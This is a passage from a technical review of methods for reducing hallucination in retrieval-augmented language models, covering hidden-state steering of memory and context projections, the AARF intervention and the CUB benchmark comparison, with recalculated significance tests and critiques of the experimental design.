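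To test this directly, researchers could give a model the same questions and texts under both prompts and have people mark the unsupported statements in each explanation. They could then calculate the memory and context projections at every statement and compare how well the projections separate supported from unsupported statements under each prompt. Comparing statements at similar positions and with similar entropy would help rule out length and uncertainty as causes of any difference.

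## Changing the balance directly

Islam and colleagues also changed the memory and context projections directly while the model was generating its response. At best, they counted about a fifth fewer hallucinated responses, but the evidence is weaker than their p-values suggest. In a wider comparison of ways to make models follow a supplied text, rewording the prompt worked as well as altering the model's internals in most tests. Several methods also made models worse at ignoring irrelevant text.

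### What an intervention can show

Hallucinated responses have a larger memory projection, but this is only a correlation and could be a by-product of uncertainty, response length or the type of task. An intervention changes the projection while keeping the question, the text and the model's weights the same. If the projection merely reflects uncertainty, changing it should not affect hallucination.

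A change in the output doesn't prove that the direction does what its name suggests. A large enough push in almost any direction can disrupt a model, and a disrupted model may write shorter or vaguer responses that contain fewer unsupported claims. The usual control is to make an equally large change elsewhere and compare the effects.

Sun and colleagues, who built the ReDeEP detector, included such a control when they disturbed parts of Llama-2-7B. They matched 32 copying heads with the nearest other heads in the same layers, and five feed-forward networks with their nearest neighbours in adjacent layers. The selected parts' depth in the model is therefore unlikely to explain why disturbing them did more damage. Islam and colleagues report no equivalent test with random directions.

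### Setting the two projections

Steering replaces a hidden state's projections on the two learned directions with chosen values and keeps everything else. If *p* and *c* are the current memory and context projections, and *m* and *k* are the chosen values, then:

new state = old state + (*m* − *p*) × memory direction + (*k* − *c*) × context direction

If the state is (2, 1, 5), the memory direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the context direction is (−0.6, 0.8, 0), then the memory projection is 2.2 and the context projection is −0.4. Subtracting the memory direction once lowers the memory projection to 1.2 and changes the state to (1.2, 0.4, 5). The context projection is still −0.4 because the directions are perpendicular. The third number doesn't change either.

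Islam and colleagues first tested whether steering could replace an instruction. They compared the steered model's answers with those it gave when explicitly instructed in the prompt which source to use. On a scale where 1 means the answers always matched, agreement ranged from 0.827 to 0.960 across models and question sets.

These figures are hard to judge because Islam and colleagues do not report how often the answers would match without steering. Suppose the text and the model's memory lead to the same answer on 70 of 100 questions. An unsteered model would already match the instructed answer on those 70. If steering did not change those answers, an agreement of 0.827 would mean that the steered model matched on only about 13 of the other 30, and 0.960 would mean 26. Minder and colleagues avoided this problem by using only questions on which the text and the model's memory conflict.

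### Fewer hallucinated responses

The second test used 450 RAGTruth examples, with the larger model Llama-3.1-70B as the judge of whether each response contained a hallucination:

| Setting | Hallucinated responses | Share of 450 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 243 | 54.0% |
| Memory projection set to 2.1 | 202 | 44.9% |
| Context projection set to 1.94 | 221 | 49.1% |
| Both | 193 | 42.9% |

The chosen values nearly equal the average projections (2.09 and 1.94) that Islam and colleagues found in responses without hallucinations. For a typical hallucinated response, steering lowers the memory projection by about 0.13 and raises the context projection by about 0.08. Changing the memory projection had the larger effect, but steering also changed it more, so the counts don't show that memory matters more.

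It would be surprising if such a small shift in the average alone removed a sixth of the hallucinated responses. Steering also gives every steered token the same projection. Normally, the projection varies from token to token, and the model may use that variation. Setting the memory projection to 2.23, the average in hallucinated responses, could separate the two effects. If hallucinations fell just as much, the cause would be the loss of variation, not the lower level.

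The counts also don't show whether steering made the responses shorter, less complete or less true. *One SPACE to Rule Them All* distinguishes between factual errors and departures from the supplied text, and reports that interventions to reduce one often make the other worse. It also finds that the two kinds of error involve overlapping parts of the hidden-state space, and proposes editing those parts to reduce both at once.

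Even with both projections set, 193 responses still contained hallucinations, so the memory direction can't be the whole cause, as Islam and colleagues accept.

### Checking the statistics

A *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if steering had no effect. Islam and colleagues report p-values from Fisher's exact test, which compares the proportions in two independent groups. Applying that test to their counts gives different results:

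| Compared with no steering | Reported p-value | Recalculated p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Memory set to 2.1 | under 0.0001 | 0.0076 |
| Context set to 1.94 | 0.048 | 0.16 |
| Both | under 0.0001 | 0.0011 |

The recalculated values are two-sided, so they allow for a change in either direction. A simpler normal approximation gives similar figures of 0.006, 0.14 and 0.0009. One-sided tests would halve the values in the table, but the results still wouldn't match the reported ones.

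On the recalculated figures, the results for memory alone and for both projections together remain significant after a correction for three comparisons, but the result for context alone does not. There is also no good evidence that setting the context projection adds anything once the memory projection is fixed, since the difference between 202 and 193 has a p-value of about 0.6.

Fisher's test isn't ideal here, because the steered and unsteered responses answer the same 450 prompts. A paired test, such as McNemar's, looks only at the prompts where the verdict changed. For the context setting, the net fall of 22 could come from very different numbers of changes:

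| Hallucinated only without steering | Hallucinated only with steering | Paired p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | under 0.00001 |
| 73 | 51 | 0.048 |
| 124 | 102 | 0.14 |

The last row is roughly the case where a prompt's verdict without steering does not help predict its verdict with steering, so the result is close to that of the unpaired test. The middle row matches the reported 0.048. Islam and colleagues may therefore have run a paired test and described it as Fisher's, but this can't be confirmed because a paired test needs the verdicts for each prompt and they report only the totals.

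### The unsteered count

A statistical test can't isolate the effect of steering if the groups also differ in other ways. They may here, because the unsteered count of 243 matches the human labels for Llama-3-8B's responses, and Llama-3.1-70B would be unlikely to reach the same number when judging a newer model's responses.

If the 243 came from the human labels, the steered results differ from it in the model that wrote the responses and in the judge, as well as in the steering. The whole fall could then be due to a judge that missed some hallucinations. Comparing the steered settings with one another avoids this problem, provided they all had the same judge. But the largest difference among them, between 221 and 193, has a p-value of about 0.07 in an unpaired test.

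A simple remedy would be to generate new responses from Llama-3.1-8B without steering and have Llama-3.1-70B judge them in the same way as the steered ones. Human annotators could check a sample from each group to see whether the judge makes similar mistakes on both.

### Turning parts of the model up or down

Sun and colleagues developed a different intervention, AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN), which needs no learned directions. It calculates ReDeEP's hallucination score for each token. If the score is above a threshold, it amplifies the output of the selected copying heads and weakens that of the selected feed-forward networks. On RAGTruth, it multiplies the copying heads' output by 5 and the feed-forward networks' output by 0.2. These changes are much more drastic than Islam and colleagues' adjustment of the average projections, but they affect only tokens that score above the threshold.

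GPT-4o compared pairs of responses for truthfulness, one written with AARF and one without. Islam and colleagues report that AARF won 172 comparisons, tied 179 and lost 99. A paired test on the wins and losses gives a p-value of about 0.00001.

The judging was not blind, though. GPT-4o's prompt template labelled the two answers "AARF" and "Baseline" and put the AARF answer first. The labels or the order could have influenced the choice. Hiding the labels and judging each pair in both orders would be a better test.

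AARF's 73 net wins and the 50 fewer hallucinated responses from steering both projections may look comparable, but they measure different things. A win depends on which of two answers is better, while the hallucination count depends on whether an answer contains any unsupported statement at all:

| Unsupported statements before | Unsupported statements after | Likely verdict | Change in hallucinated responses |
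|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Win | None |
| 1 | 0 | Win | One fewer |
| 0 | 0 | Tie, or a win for either answer | None |
| 0 | 2 | Loss | One more |

An intervention could therefore be preferred in many comparisons without reducing the number of responses that contain hallucinations, by removing some of the errors from responses that had several. The two experiments also used different judges, and GPT-4o judged which answer was more *truthful*, which is not necessarily the one better supported by the text. To compare the methods, researchers would have to apply both to the same model and have one judge count unsupported statements.

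### Prompting, training, decoding and steering

It makes sense to try instructing a model before altering its hidden states. In the CoPE experiments, an instruction to use only the text raised the share of supported statements more than a step-by-step prompt did. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares instructions with more elaborate methods. It covers seven techniques and 11 models, though not every technique works with every model. The techniques do not include Islam and colleagues' two directions.

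The questions in CounterFact are about simple facts, such as where a band was formed, and each comes with a single sentence of text, while those in Natural Questions come with passages from Wikipedia. For both sets, Hagström and colleagues used texts that gave the right answer, contradicted it or were irrelevant. The score is the percentage of answers that match the text or, when the text is irrelevant, the percentage that stay the same as when the model has no text.

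Four of the techniques can increase a model's use of the text:

- Prompting uses whichever of 12 candidate prompts works best on a small set of examples.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on relevant, contradicting, irrelevant and missing texts.
- COIECD is a *decoding* method, which changes how the model picks its next token. It compares the predictions with and without the text, looks for signs of a conflict, and adjusts the prediction when it finds one.
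- PH3 is the closest to steering. In the version that favours the text, it suppresses attention heads that promote memorised answers.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the costs as Hagström and colleagues rate them:

| Method | Cost to set up | Cost to run | CounterFact, contradicting | CounterFact, irrelevant | Natural Questions, contradicting | Natural Questions, irrelevant |
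|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 25.9 | 84.5 | 65.0 | 31.0 |
| Prompting | Low | Low | 98.6 | 35.3 | 66.7 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning | High | Low | 62.3 | 81.0 | 52.7 | 48.1 |
| COIECD | Medium | Medium | 9.1 | 90.6 | 60.1 | 40.8 |
| PH3, favouring the text | High | Low | 84.0 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 26.9 |

On CounterFact, prompting and PH3 made the model follow contradicting texts far more often, but also made it change its answer far more often after an irrelevant sentence. Prompting increased both more than PH3 did. PH3's trade-off was even worse in the same model without instruction tuning, where it raised the score for contradicting texts from 36.0 to 96.3 but cut the score for irrelevant ones from 79.0 to 16.7.

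Hagström and colleagues call this trade-off fundamental because no technique did best with every type of text. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception on CounterFact, where a better prompt raised its score for contradicting texts from 25.7 to 95.6 and lowered its score for irrelevant ones only from 96.0 to 94.0. On Natural Questions, however, prompting made it follow contradicting passages slightly less.

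The large gains on CounterFact also come partly from its weak default prompt, which had no instructions or worked examples. The default prompts for the other two question sets had both. On Natural Questions, none of the four methods in the table improved the score for contradicting passages by more than two points. A technique that works well on one-sentence facts may therefore do little for an explanation based on a longer text.

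On irrelevant texts, a model scores well for keeping its original answer even when that answer is wrong. About 14% of the supposedly irrelevant Natural Questions passages led most of the models to switch to the correct answer, so some of those passages were probably relevant. The third dataset, DRUID, consists of fact-checking claims and has only about 17 irrelevant examples, too few to compare the methods.

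Following the text also makes answers less accurate when the text is false. The prompt that made GPT-4.1 follow contradicting sentences reduced its share of true answers on those questions from 72.7% to 4.4%. Fixing the context projection at 1.94 could similarly reduce accuracy, because the value stays the same whether the passage is reliable, false or irrelevant. AARF's threshold is more selective, but it responds to signs of hallucination rather than the quality of the text.

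Another technique in the comparison has the model make this judgement itself. In separate steps, the model checks whether the text is relevant and whether its answer is faithful to the text, and it can then correct the answer. This needs no tuning but takes a lot of computation. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions, it raised the score for irrelevant passages from 31.0 to 73.3 but lowered that for contradicting passages from 65.0 to 52.2.

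The relevance judgements help explain the loss. On CounterFact, the model recognised 99% of the texts with the right answer as relevant, but only 11% of the texts that contradicted it. GPT-4.1 recognised 82% of the contradicting texts. Models often labelled a text irrelevant on the grounds that it got the fact wrong, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore their own memory. An extra reasoning step can make a model less faithful to the text if the model uses that step to check the text against its memory.
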